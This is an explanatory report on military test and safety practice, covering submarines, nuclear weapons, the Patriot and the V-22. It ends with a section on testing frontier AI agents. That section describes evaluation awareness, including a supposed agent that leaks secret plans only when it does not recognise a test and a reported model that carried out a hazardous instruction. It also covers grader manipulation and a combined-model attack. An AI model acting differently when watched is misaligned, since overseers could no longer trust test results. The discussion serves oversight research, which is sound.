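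- **The trials must resemble real use.** An enemy will look for the conditions in which the weapon fails and try to create them, so the failure rate in war may be much higher than on the range.
- **Testers must recognize every failure.** When hills hid the ground from Joint STARS, the Air Force wanted to record "nothing significant to report". DOT&E objected that the crew could not see anything.
- **Nobody may choose the number of trials, or discard any, after seeing the results.** The Army agency that left out some Sergeant York trials may have had good reasons, but a decision like that can turn a failure into a pass.

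### When the numbers are out of reach

When a failure is rare, the best option is often to measure something more common. DOT&E made the Army test the AH-64D Apache alongside the older AH-64A. The new helicopters scored 300 kills and had no friendly-fire incidents, while the old ones scored 75 kills and had 34 friendly-fire incidents. Differences that large are convincing evidence, even without thousands of trials, that the new helicopter is better than the old one, but they do not show how often it would kill friendly troops over years of use.

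Testers can also get more data from each trial. The Army's experiment center did this by counting 1,200 opportunities to engage aircraft instead of 51 trials. If all 1,200 had been independent, zero failures would have ruled out failure rates above about 0.25 percent. But many of them involved the same crews, weather and terrain, so they provided far less evidence than 1,200 independent trials would have.

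Testers can also look for the conditions in which a weapon stops working. DOT&E required tests of the Air Force's sensor fuzed weapon, an antitank bomb, at many altitudes and against countermeasures. The tests confirmed that it became less effective as altitude, dive angle and time of flight increased, and DOT&E approved it only for low, level or shallow attacks. Commanders can act on that limit even though nobody knows the exact failure rate within it.

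Simulation can supply thousands of extra trials at little cost, if it matches reality. For the F-22 fighter, DOT&E wanted pilots to fly real missions so that engineers could check the simulator against them. The Navy can't safely fire supersonic missiles at a crewed ship, so for a new version of its DDG-51 destroyer it proposed combining limited live tests with modeling. DOT&E wanted an uncrewed test ship fitted with the new defenses, at an estimated cost of $320 million to $470 million. It argued that earlier tests on such a ship had exposed faults that tests on crewed ships could not have found, and that the Navy couldn't validate its model without data from uncrewed tests.

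Hardware engineers can sometimes reduce the number of trials by testing safeguards separately. If an accident requires two independent safeguards to fail at once, they can test each for a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. That takes 5,990 trials in total instead of three million, though confidence in the combined result falls to about 90 percent. As with the bomb rack's interlock and pin, this method doesn't work if one cause can disable both safeguards. Testers report whatever remains unknown as a limitation and may ask for more tests after production begins.

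### Does testing delay weapons?

Officials who buy weapons have long complained that DOT&E slows them down. In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel concluded that the office was impeding acquisition reform with unnecessary oversight and excessive reporting. The next year the department asked Congress to reduce the office's powers, but GAO objected that the problems were "perceived rather than documented", and the proposals failed. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar complaint when he cut the office's staff by more than half.

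The most detailed count comes from the office itself. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) examined 115 programs that had fallen at least about six months behind schedule, some of them by more than a decade. Most had several causes of delay:

| Cause of delay | Programs affected, out of 115 |
|---|---|
| Testers found performance problems | 87 |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 |
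| Manufacturing, software development or integration | 61 |
| Problems in carrying out the tests | 26 |

Of the 87 programs with performance problems, 38 had problems only in developmental tests, 17 only in operational tests, and 32 in both. All 26 programs that had trouble carrying out tests, such as a lack of ships or targets, also had at least one other cause of delay. DOT&E concluded that faults in weapons, not the tests that reveal them, cause delays.

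This is mostly persuasive, but DOT&E was defending its own record, and the study does not show how much each cause contributed to a delay. If a program was four years late, a missing target ship might have caused one month of the delay or three years of it. The study also measures delay against the planned schedule, so it doesn't count time that planners had already set aside for testing. It is therefore better evidence that testing alone rarely delays a program than that testing takes little time.

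In 2011, the Pentagon's top buying official commissioned an independent assessment, which also found no significant evidence that testers typically add unplanned requirements, costs or delays. That same year, DOT&E calculated that operational testing added about 1 percent to the cost of an average program. Even that small share can strain a program's budget because it comes due late in development, when money is short.

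In 2015, GAO asked the military services which programs had had serious disputes with DOT&E over the previous five years. They named 42 out of 454. GAO studied ten of the worst disputes and found that DOT&E had raised valid concerns in all ten, but three involved considerable costs or delays. In one of them, DOT&E wanted the Navy to set off an underwater explosion near its new aircraft carrier, the *Gerald R. Ford*, before the ship's first deployment. This could have delayed the deployment by one to six months. The Navy had earlier proposed testing the next carrier instead, which would have delayed finding any weaknesses by five to seven years.

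Frank Kendall, who ran weapons buying at the Pentagon and later led the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that DOT&E was "value-added" but also "burdensome", and that scaling it back might make some sense. Programs create part of the burden themselves. DOT&E has complained that many enter operational testing with serious problems that earlier tests had already found.

Skipping tests did not save the Army much time on the Sergeant York. By the time Weinberger cancelled it, the Army expected to field the gun about three and a half years late. GAO could not determine how much of the delay came from the rushed plan and how much from the gun's technical problems. But the Army used a similar plan for the Multiple Launch Rocket System and fielded it in just over six years, four months late. The rocket launcher was a simpler weapon, with no radar and no moving targets to hit. Its managers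 also scheduled a final operational test before full-rate production, while the Sergeant York's original plan left that test until after full-rate production began.

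## What does the military's record with dangerous systems show?

Testers examine a weapon for a few months, but the military may have to keep it safe for decades afterward. It has done this very well with submarines and, though the evidence is less certain, with nuclear weapons. It did worse with the Patriot missile, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and with the V-22 Osprey, whose managers knew about deadly mechanical faults for years before those faults caused crashes.

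### SUBSAFE

On April 10, 1963, the submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive off the northeastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. A senior Navy engineer gave Congress the most likely explanation in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003). The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, on the condition that the work didn't delay the ship. Fourteen percent of those joints were substandard, which implied more than 400 bad joints on board.

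At least one joint probably gave way at depth and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew needed compressed air to force water out of the ballast tanks, but ice probably blocked the air pipes. The Navy had received a clear warning from the ultrasonic tests, yet it sent the submarine on a deep dive without using the new method on the other 95 percent of the joints.

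The Navy created its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, 54 days after the sinking. The program is meant only to keep water out of a submarine and, if water gets in, to bring the submarine back to the surface. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Engineers mark a boundary around the parts that matter for flooding and recovery, and SUBSAFE's rules apply to everything inside that boundary.

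Those rules require what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as signed weld forms, pressure test results and records of the material in each part. If the evidence is missing, the Navy can't certify the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". MIL-STD-882 is more lenient because it lets an official accept a risk based on an engineer's estimate.

SUBSAFE also divides authority among three groups. Program managers handle cost and schedule and assemble the evidence for certification. A separate technical authority sets the requirements and decides whether to allow departures from them. The safety and quality office audits the work. Each group can stop a certification until someone resolves its objection. A program executive officer, who is a buying official, still gives the final signature for a new submarine, but only after settling any dissent and confirming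 that the other groups concur.

Auditors examine the evidence for each submarine before it goes to sea. They also inspect the organizations that do the work, including contractors, shipyards and the Navy's own headquarters. After certification, anyone who opens a part inside the boundary must sign for the repair and show that the part meets the requirements again. Everyone in the program takes annual training on *Thresher* that includes a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

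By Sullivan's count, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* counts 15. The Navy has never lost a submarine that SUBSAFE had certified. USS *Scorpion*, lost with its crew of 99 in 1968, was not certified. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* incorrectly claims that no US submarine has gone down since SUBSAFE began.

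*Scorpion* had no certificate because the Navy, under Cold War pressure, had shortened its overhaul and put off the SUBSAFE inspections. This is evidence that a sufficiently senior officer could set the program aside to save time. The submarine's loss is weaker evidence that the program works, because Leveson thinks the most likely cause was one of its own torpedoes exploding in the torpedo room, and Sullivan says SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss.

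At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in the 40 years before Sullivan's testimony. Luck can't plausibly explain a difference that large, though better submarines may explain part of it. The old rate includes primitive boats from the 1910s and 1920s, and some of them sank after collisions, which SUBSAFE does little to prevent. SUBSAFE's narrow scope also makes its record look better. In 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to USS *Miami*, and the Navy scrapped the submarine instead of repairing it. The loss doesn't count against SUBSAFE because fire is another program's responsibility.

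Two decades without losing a SUBSAFE-certified submarine made people careless. Reviewers in the mid-1980s found that staff had begun treating standards as goals and had grown lax about assembling submarines. The Navy set up the independent safety and quality office only in 1985, and that office's audits helped expose the problem. SUBSAFE recovered because people assigned to look for faults found them before another submarine sank.

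Auditors missed a serious deception, however. Elaine Thomas, director of metallurgy at a Tacoma foundry, falsified strength and toughness results for more than 240 batches of steel. The foundry belonged to Bradken, the Navy's leading supplier of cast high-yield steel for submarines, according to the Justice Department's *Former metallurgist lab director pleads guilty*. The fraud lasted about three decades and affected parts meant for 30 submarines. A judge sentenced Thomas to 30 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). Auditors who check that a signed test record exists can't tell whether its results are true unless someone repeats the test.

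### Nuclear weapons

The military uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Since 1968, designers have had to meet numerical limits on accidental nuclear detonation. In normal storage and handling, the chance must be below one in a billion over a weapon's life. In an accident such as a plane crash or fire, it must be below one in a million. If the conventional explosives that start the nuclear reaction go off at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must also be below one in a million.

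Testers would need about three billion trials without a failure to demonstrate the first limit, so designers must rely on physics and independent safeguards. An accident in January 1961 showed how weak the early safeguards were. A B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the weapons' electrical parts, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from detonating.

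Sandia's engineers responded in the 1970s with a design based on strong links and weak links. They enclose the parts that trigger the detonation behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Electricity can get through only by way of two very sturdy switches, called strong links. One closes after receiving a coded signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to imitate, and the other closes after the weapon undergoes the motions of a real flight. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate, such as a capacitor, and that is sure to fail under milder conditions than the strong links. In a fire, the heat should destroy the weak link while the strong links still hold, so that the weapon can no longer detonate.

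This design has an advantage over the bomb rack's pin and interlock because engineers only have to show that one part fails at a lower temperature than another, which they can test in an oven. They don't have to predict how the fire will start or estimate how often crews forget a step.

The military was slow to install the new design. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to review the stockpile. In *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), Drell's panel reported that only about half of the weapons had the modern electrical system, 13 years after it entered service, and that about a quarter had explosives that resist fire and impact. On the new Trident II missile, the Navy had placed the warheads around a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate. In June 1990, while the panel was at work, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the SRAM-A, an older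 missile, removed from bombers on alert because of concerns about its safety in a fire.

The panel also reported that new three-dimensional computer calculations had shown a greater risk of accidental detonation in some warheads than experts had believed. The one-in-a-million limit had not changed, but engineers had been too confident that these warheads met it. A strict limit gives little protection if the model used to check it is wrong, and engineers needed faster computers to find this error.

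The MIT Energy Initiative is right that the United States has never accidentally set off a nuclear explosion. That is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the weapons meet the numerical limits. The Pentagon's public list has 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. If all 32 had given a complete weapon a chance to detonate, zero detonations would rule out only detonation rates above about 9 percent per accident. Some of the bombs lacked their nuclear core, so the evidence is even weaker. In Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, conventional explosives in crashed bombs went off and scattered plutonium.

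Control over the weapons has depended more on people following procedures, with worse results. In August 2007 an Air Force crew flew six cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing they carried nuclear warheads, and nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours. The missiles' strong links would still have worked in Louisiana, but they don't track where the missiles are.

### The Patriot shootdowns

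The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. On April 2 a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

A Patriot's software classifies objects partly by how they move. It labeled the Tornado, which was descending toward its airfield, as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. In its 2004 summary of the accident, the British Ministry of Defence found that the classification rules were too broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world rather than the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery had limited communications with other units, so its crew couldn't easily check what they were seeing.

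The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. They believed they were under attack and fired. The Ministry of Defence thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado because of its change of course.

In the second case, the software reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Scharre explains in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently as a precaution. The system was in an automatic firing mode, so the order allowed it to launch. The officer was supervising the weapon, but the order had an effect nobody intended.

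In a 2005 summary of its Patriot review, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in a period when Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. The system's designers had expected heavy missile attacks, which justified quick and largely automatic firing, but in Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

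This ratio makes even a good classifier dangerous. Suppose the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be for friendly aircraft. An operational test with a few hundred friendly flights would probably not reveal the problem. In a war with many missiles and few friendly planes, the same error rate might be acceptable.

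John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that automation had turned crews into supervisors, but that they lacked the expertise to supervise. Training concentrated on routine drills, although deciding when to doubt a machine takes more skill than operating it. The software's broad classification rule produced false alarms, and crews who had learned to trust the software were poorly prepared to question them. Better training might have helped the crew that fired on the Tornado, but they had one minute, poor communications and no identification signal, leaving them little independent information.

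### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. Its Joint Program Office rates risks using MIL-STD-882's categories, so the aircraft is a good test of whether formal risk acceptance reduces danger or only records it. Four crashes since 2022 have killed 20 service members. GAO and the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which oversees the program office, published separate reviews on the same day in December 2025.

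Moldafsky (2026), in *Osprey Aircraft*, testimony to Congress based on GAO's review, gives the status of the program office's 79 risk assessments since 2010:

| Status in June 2025 | Assessments |
|---|---|
| Closed: fixes or new procedures in place, and an official had accepted the remaining risk | 45 |
| Open: the program office knew of the risk but had not fully analyzed it or responded with a fix | 19 |
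| Monitored: the program office was watching for trends | 15 |

Six of the monitored risks, such as bird strikes, apply to military aircraft in general. The other 28 unresolved risks had a median age of about nine years, and 17 of them had been unresolved for six to 14 years. Eight serious risks had been unresolved for a median of ten years, according to Marine Corps Times (2025).

NAVAIR counted differently, according to the aviation news site The Air Current. It listed 12 unresolved risks that could each cause a catastrophe at least once per million flight hours, which makes them Serious, and 16 rarer catastrophic risks. The total is also 28, but the risks aren't all the same, because NAVAIR included some that officials had already accepted. No other Navy aircraft had as many of the more frequent catastrophic risks. The F-35 had more catastrophic risks in total, but only two were this frequent.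 The V-22's catastrophic risks had gone unresolved for more than ten years on average, compared with six for other Navy aircraft, according to the Associated Press' *Navy investigation finds Osprey safety issues were allowed to grow for years* (2025).

A long-standing risk hasn't necessarily been neglected, since some faults are very hard to fix. The histories of two faults are more informative than the totals.

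Each engine on the V-22 drives its rotor through a clutch. If the clutch slips and then suddenly grips again, the surge of power can wreck the transmission. The program office first saw this happen in 2010 and rated it Serious. Engineers redesigned the clutch and updated the pilots' procedures and simulators, but they didn't fully understand how the part was failing. In June 2022, the fault brought down a V-22 in California and killed five Marines. Until 2023, the program office set no limit on how many hours each clutch assembly could fly before replacement.

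That limit seems to have helped. In *V-22 Program Update*, the Navy's testimony to Congress, Dougherty and Walsh (2026) report more than 127,000 flight hours since then without an incident. Statistically, a clean record of that length rules out incident rates above about one in 42,000 hours. All V-22s together have flown roughly 840,000 hours since the aircraft's introduction, and even that many hours without an incident would be too few to show that the rate is below one in a million, where the risk would no longer be Serious.

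Impurities in a steel alloy can create weak points in the V-22's transmission gears. A gearbox failure, probably caused by these impurities, destroyed an Air Force V-22 off Japan in November 2023 and killed all eight people aboard. *Flawed metal & failed communication* (Head, 2024) found ten earlier in-flight failures that engineers had attributed to the same defect. The manufacturer and the program office had analyzed the problem, but nobody gave pilots information that might have changed how they responded to warning signs.

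The Associated Press reports that the manufacturing defect dated back to 2006, and that the program office did not formally assess or accept the risk until March 2024. This is hard to reconcile with Head's evidence of earlier risk assessments. Engineers may have studied parts of the problem without anyone making a formal decision about the whole. Either way, the formal acceptance should have come first, but it came four months after eight people had died, in the same month that the fleet returned to flight after a three-month grounding.

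Cleaner steel will reduce the risk but won't change its official rating. Engineers estimated that the flaw could cause up to seven catastrophic failures per million flight hours, according to The Air Current. A December 2024 assessment predicted that a new steelmaking process would cut the risk by 85 percent. That would leave about 1.05 failures per million hours, still just above the threshold for a Serious rating. Officials who looked only at the matrix would see no difference between the old gears and the new ones.

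### Did accepting the risks reduce them?

The V-22 program office was fairly good at finding hazards. Parts failures contributed to seven of the aircraft's 12 most severe mishaps over four years, and engineers had already recorded the risks behind those failures, according to Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025). NAVAIR blamed the catastrophic outcomes of five of the 12 mishaps on a failure to deal with those risks in time. Moldafsky told lawmakers at a February 2026 hearing that the difficulty was in closing risks rather than identifying them, according to Alert 5's *Lawmakers grill military leaders at V-22 hearing*.

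Fixing a known risk requires money and available aircraft as well as engineering. The program office had to get the Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force to pay for fixes and take aircraft out of service to install them, and the three services had different priorities and tolerances for risk. Reviews in 2001, 2009 and 2017 had also recommended improvements, but none had set up a way to track whether the recommendations were carried out. MIL-STD-882 doesn't give the people who keep a program's hazard log a budget to fix the hazards in it.

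No one regularly added the risks together, either. NAVAIR applies strict standards when it first certifies an aircraft, but it reported in its review that it does not regularly check whether accumulated risks still meet them. If each of the 12 Serious risks occurred once per million flight hours, the aircraft would suffer 12 catastrophes per million hours. Those risks have actually led to three catastrophic outcomes in about 840,000 hours, or 3.6 per million, so some of the estimates may be too pessimistic. But even the actual rate is about 36 times the usual military limit of one catastrophic failure per 10 million hours.

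The log also left out many human causes of accidents. GAO found that 138 of the 242 reported causes of serious V-22 accidents were human errors during flight operations, including poor supervision and training, while 73 were failures of parts. Units had complained about overworked mechanics and inexperienced crews, but the program office ruled these concerns out of scope because the services manage people and training. SLDinfo's *Putting the Osprey in the Dock* (2025), a defense commentary, criticizes GAO for separating mechanical risks too sharply from staffing and training risks. That criticism applies better to the program office, since GAO recommended that officials consider both kinds together.

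The V-22's overall record gives its defenders some support. Military Times' *V-22 Osprey at risk of more catastrophic mishaps, Navy review finds* (2025) acknowledges that the Marine Corps version has had a lower mishap rate than fleet averages. GAO's comparison is less favorable, but it also counts the second most severe class of accident. By that broader measure, the Marine version was among the ten worst of 21 Navy and Marine aircraft in nine of ten years, which could still place it near the middle. The Air Force version had the highest rate of 37 aircraft types in five of nine years.

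GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) also found that serious accident rates in 2023 and 2024 were 36 to 88 percent above each service's average for the previous eight years. The increase is based on only 18 accidents, so chance may account for some of it. Known faults caused fatal crashes, so the case against the program office doesn't depend on the increase.

The Navy's best reply is that the process has removed many risks. Dougherty and Walsh say the program eliminated 29 risks and downgraded five over 20 years. The V-22 Joint Program Office's *V-22 Osprey and the 2026 Marine Aviation Plan* (2026) describes all 29 as catastrophic and lists 176 completed hardware changes related to safety. These are real reductions, and GAO's 45 closed assessments reflect finished fixes or new procedures as well as acceptance of the remaining risk. The process works when somebody pays for a fix and follows it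 through, because signing off on a risk or logging it does not by itself make the aircraft safer.

The fixes are arriving slowly. The program began installing gearboxes with the cleaner steel in January 2026. It expects to finish in 2029 for the Air Force and Navy and in 2033 for the Marine Corps, according to Defense One's *Another Osprey makes emergency landing* (2026). Redesigned clutch assemblies should begin to arrive in late 2027. On February 3, 2026, a week before the hearing, a cracked gearbox forced a Marine V-22 to land early in Hawaii, but nobody was hurt. The aircraft had an interim gearbox and was flying under restrictions, which suggests that the temporary precautions helped but did not eliminate the danger.

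The Navy had closed 24 of its review's 32 recommendations by the time of the hearing, and a new group of senior officers from all three services now oversees the program. GAO still listed all five of its recommendations as open in July. NAVAIR's review reaffirmed that the V-22 was airworthy "under established controls" (NAVAIR, 2025), but also found that the aircraft's total risk had been growing since it entered service. Both conclusions are possible in a system that defines acceptable risk as whatever the proper official will accept.

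### What separates the stronger cases

SUBSAFE guards against a submarine flooding and being unable to surface, and nuclear safety guards against a weapon producing a nuclear yield by accident. Each catastrophe can be defined in a sentence, and neither definition has changed much in half a century, so engineers could spend decades improving their defenses against the same event. The V-22's managers had to divide money among dozens of risks, and they could always postpone work on one of them.

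Submarines and warheads also have a safe state to fall back on. The Navy can keep a submarine in port if its safety is in doubt, and a warhead can become inoperable in a fire. The Patriot has no equivalent, because a crew that doesn't shoot may let an incoming missile kill the people it is protecting. A safeguard against one catastrophe can therefore make another more likely, so a rule as simple as SUBSAFE's won't work for the Patriot.

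Independent authority matters most where a fix is expensive. SUBSAFE's technical authority can stop a submarine from sailing. Sandia's engineers could design safer weapons but couldn't make the military refit the old ones, many of which were still in service when Drell's panel reported to Congress. The V-22's program office had even less independence, because it was responsible for keeping the aircraft flying and depended on the services for money.

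Slow change has helped mainly by keeping evidence valid. A submarine's SUBSAFE record is still accurate years later because workers document every repair inside the boundary. But slow change doesn't help when the design is faulty, as the V-22's gears show. The Patriot's main weakness was that its software had to classify the objects it detected, and its classifications became less reliable when the mix of aircraft and missiles changed. A strong link doesn't classify anything and stays open unless it receives the right signal.

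Four cases can't establish a general rule, and the Navy created SUBSAFE, the best of these programs, only after losing 129 people. Still, a government AI laboratory could copy SUBSAFE's audits and separate authorities without waiting for better science. It would be harder to find an equally clear catastrophe to guard against. The laboratory might start with a single event that inspectors can recognize, such as a model's weights leaving without permission, and assign other dangers to separate programs, as the Navy does with fire.

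## Which assumptions behind military testing fail for frontier AI?

Weapons testers, like the Navy's submarine inspectors, depend on old evidence staying valid. They assume a missile in storage resembles the ones they fired on the range, and that a result from March still holds in September. Both assumptions can fail for agents built on frontier models, even if nobody changes their software.

The department is already developing agents for command and control, the work of directing forces toward a mission. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. In its announcement, the department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines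 how much confidence current test methods could justify in such systems.

### A study of 240 testing practices

The researchers screened 26 public documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices, such as metrics, protocols and required procedures. They identified what each practice assumes about the system under test and kept only assumptions that a document stated or directly implied, which left eight. They then worked out how the properties of AI agents, such as lasting memory and the ability to delegate work to other agents, would make each assumption less likely to hold. They also interviewed a dozen experts in military testing, defense buying, AI evaluation and policy.

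The study didn't test any agents. Its conclusions about how agents affect the assumptions are mostly inferences, and many of the remedies it discusses come from preprints and haven't been tried in command and control. Classified programs may have solved some of the problems, and much of what testers know never reaches a public document. The researchers also found their interviewees through personal relationships. The study is therefore good evidence of gaps in the published methods, but it can't show that any particular agent is unsafe.

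The gaps are mainly in reasoning, not in the amount of testing. An assurance case has claims about a system, evidence for them, and an argument linking the two. If soldiers fire 50 Javelin missiles without a fault, the Army has evidence about those 50. To claim anything about the missiles it issues to troops, it also needs an argument, such as that they share a design and a factory with the ones tested. Richard and colleagues think this argument is the weak part of an assurance case for AI agents. Testers could complete every required test and still have little reason to expect an agent to behave the same way in the field.

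| Group | What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The system can be specified | They can sort its behavior into classes and test a sample from each | It devises new actions in pursuit of a goal |
| | They know what inputs it will receive | It chooses which sources to consult |
| | They know which tools and platforms it will connect to | It gains connections after certification |
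| It stays stable | Repeated trials are independent results of one steady process | Each step affects the next, so small differences grow |
| | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes while its software version does not |
| | Its objective stays the same | It reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Its parts explain the whole | Components work together much as they did alone | Agents send each other text that nobody specified |
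| People can supervise it | An operator understands it and has the time and authority to step in | It acts faster, and changes more, than the operator can follow |

### Specifying what an agent may do

Testers can't try every situation, so they group situations that should produce the same kind of behavior and test a few from each group. This is efficient if the situations in each group really are alike.

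Officers can't list all the plans an AI agent might make, even if they can list every unit and data feed available to it. For example, an agent that recommends where to send units across a theater of war might propose moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It might also propose moving the unit that screens the main force, watching for the enemy and shielding the force from surprise, an hour before the attack. That would leave the main force exposed when it is most vulnerable. Both proposals reassign one unit, so a tester might put them in the same group, try only the first and pass the agent. The tester could add a separate group for screening units, but that would only catch a danger somebody had already thought of.

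Testing could still support a claim about a bounded mission. Developers of self-driving cars state the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself, then test it in a sample of situations within those limits. The allocation agent's program might similarly state that the agent may move only support units, in one theater, while communications are working. Richard and colleagues warn that a battlefield is harder to describe in advance than a road. An enemy, unlike bad weather, will deliberately search for the limits of the agent's abilities.

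Testers would also have to judge the agent's whole sequence of steps, because the agent can take an unsafe action on the way to a sensible final plan. Many researchers now use a second language model to grade these steps, but such graders can be unreliable. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's stated reasoning but not its actions raised the grader's false positives by up to 90 percent. A simpler safeguard is to have conventional software check each action against a few firm rules before it takes effect, like the small program that could reject routes through closed firing zones.

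### Keeping the evidence current

Suppose another agent maintains a naval task group's shared map of ships and aircraft. Each officer who comes on watch inherits the map and the agent's earlier conclusions. At midnight the agent infers that a faint radar contact is a fishing boat. By morning the map shows a fishing boat, and the new officer can't tell that this was a guess.

The agent now acts on memories it didn't have during testing. Its software version hasn't changed, so nothing in current practice prompts anyone to retest it. Clearing its memory at every change of watch would return it to the state that passed testing, but would also remove the continuity that made the agent worth buying.

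Two planning staffs that give an agent the same problem may get different plans, even if neither makes a mistake. Testers can run the agent many times with the same version, tools and starting memory, and record how much its steps and results vary. They could then claim only that its behavior on that kind of task stays within a stated range, and watch for behavior outside that range once the agent is in service.

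Testers can monitor a fielded agent by keeping a frozen copy of the certified version and periodically giving it a sample of the same live inputs. If their outputs begin to differ, accumulated memory is a likely reason, but the comparison doesn't show which output is right. An agent that reorders a commander's priorities may be responding properly to new intelligence or may have misread the commander's intent, and the two can look identical from outside.

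Approval to field an agent would therefore need an expiry date, and somebody would have to take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty. MIL-STD-882 already requires officials to accept a risk again when it proves higher than they thought. But for agents, nobody has established how large a change in behavior should trigger a new test or a return to an earlier version.

### Combining agents that work well alone

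A planning agent might divide a campaign among three other AI agents, which plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each produces a sound plan, but the plans assume different troop positions and timetables. Testing the three agents separately would not reveal this contradiction, which appears only when the planning agent combines their work. Staff officers might once have caught it by talking to each other, but the planning agent has replaced those conversations.

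In most military systems, engineers write a specification for how two components exchange data, and testers can check both components against it. AI agents often exchange ordinary language that they compose on the spot, so one agent can mistake another's error for an established fact.

Engineers can't assume that a team of AI agents is safe because each agent is safe on its own. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two models that each complied with harmful requests less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone. The combination produced unsafe results 43 percent of the time. The attacker chose that pairing, so the figure doesn't predict how often a military planning system would fail.

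Testers could instead make a claim about one particular team of agents. They would measure how far the team's behavior departs from what they predicted after testing each agent individually, then plant known errors in the agents' messages and trace how far the errors spread. If someone added an agent or changed how the agents connect, testers would need new tests to support the claim. Even this narrower claim is difficult to establish, because a team's results can vary so much that testers can't detect the effect they are looking for. In a review that the study cites, the reported effects of seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

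Agents built on the same model can also fail together for the same reason, so a second agent that checks the first may be a poor substitute for an independent safeguard.

### Supervising at the agent's pace

The allocation agent proposes new moves whenever a unit's status changes, so the officer who reviews them has the least time for each one when the fighting is heaviest. Over several weeks, the officer approves a growing share of the proposals. The agent may have improved, or the officer may have stopped checking, and no one can tell which from the approval rate.

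Richard and colleagues derive ten narrower claims for the first three groups of assumptions but none for supervision. Judging supervision requires experiments on people, which their collection of testing practices did not include. It also requires a stable measure of the agent's performance, since nobody can tell whether an officer trusts an agent too much unless they know how often the agent is right. They do advise recording how often operators reject the agent's recommendations, and why.

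A test could go further by planting bad recommendations among good ones at a realistic pace and counting how many the officers catch. The result would apply only to those officers, that workload and those kinds of error. It would still be more informative than confirming that an officer was present, since an officer was also present when the Patriot crew shot down the Tornado.

### Models that recognize tests

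All these narrower claims depend on an agent behaving in a test as it would in the field. That is less certain if the model can tell the two apart, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) found that all 12 models studied could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones, and the companies have since released more capable models.

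A model that can recognize a test doesn't necessarily act differently in one, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes research from 2025 and 2026 in which models that mentioned being in a test often behaved more safely, but the size and even the direction of the effect differed between models, and some hardly changed their answers. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, reports that three open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test, but it found no systematic influence on outcomes overall. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" response to a simulated test but then carried out the hazardous instruction.

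*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), written by another model's developers, acknowledges that a model may still recognize tests even if it never mentions them.

Suppose an agent reveals secret plans in one of every 100 real missions but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes every test, it will pass 10,000 trials without a leak, and the usual statistics for failure-free trials will justify high confidence only about its behavior in tests. Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, since it may take more risks in a simulation where nothing real is at stake. Because testers don't know whether the results understate or overstate the danger, they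 can't correct for the error by adding a safety margin.

More realistic tests appear to help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that tests designed to resemble ordinary use brought signs of test recognition much closer to their level in actual use, though they were still up to 2.6 times as common. This supports operational testers' long-standing preference for typical users and realistic conditions.

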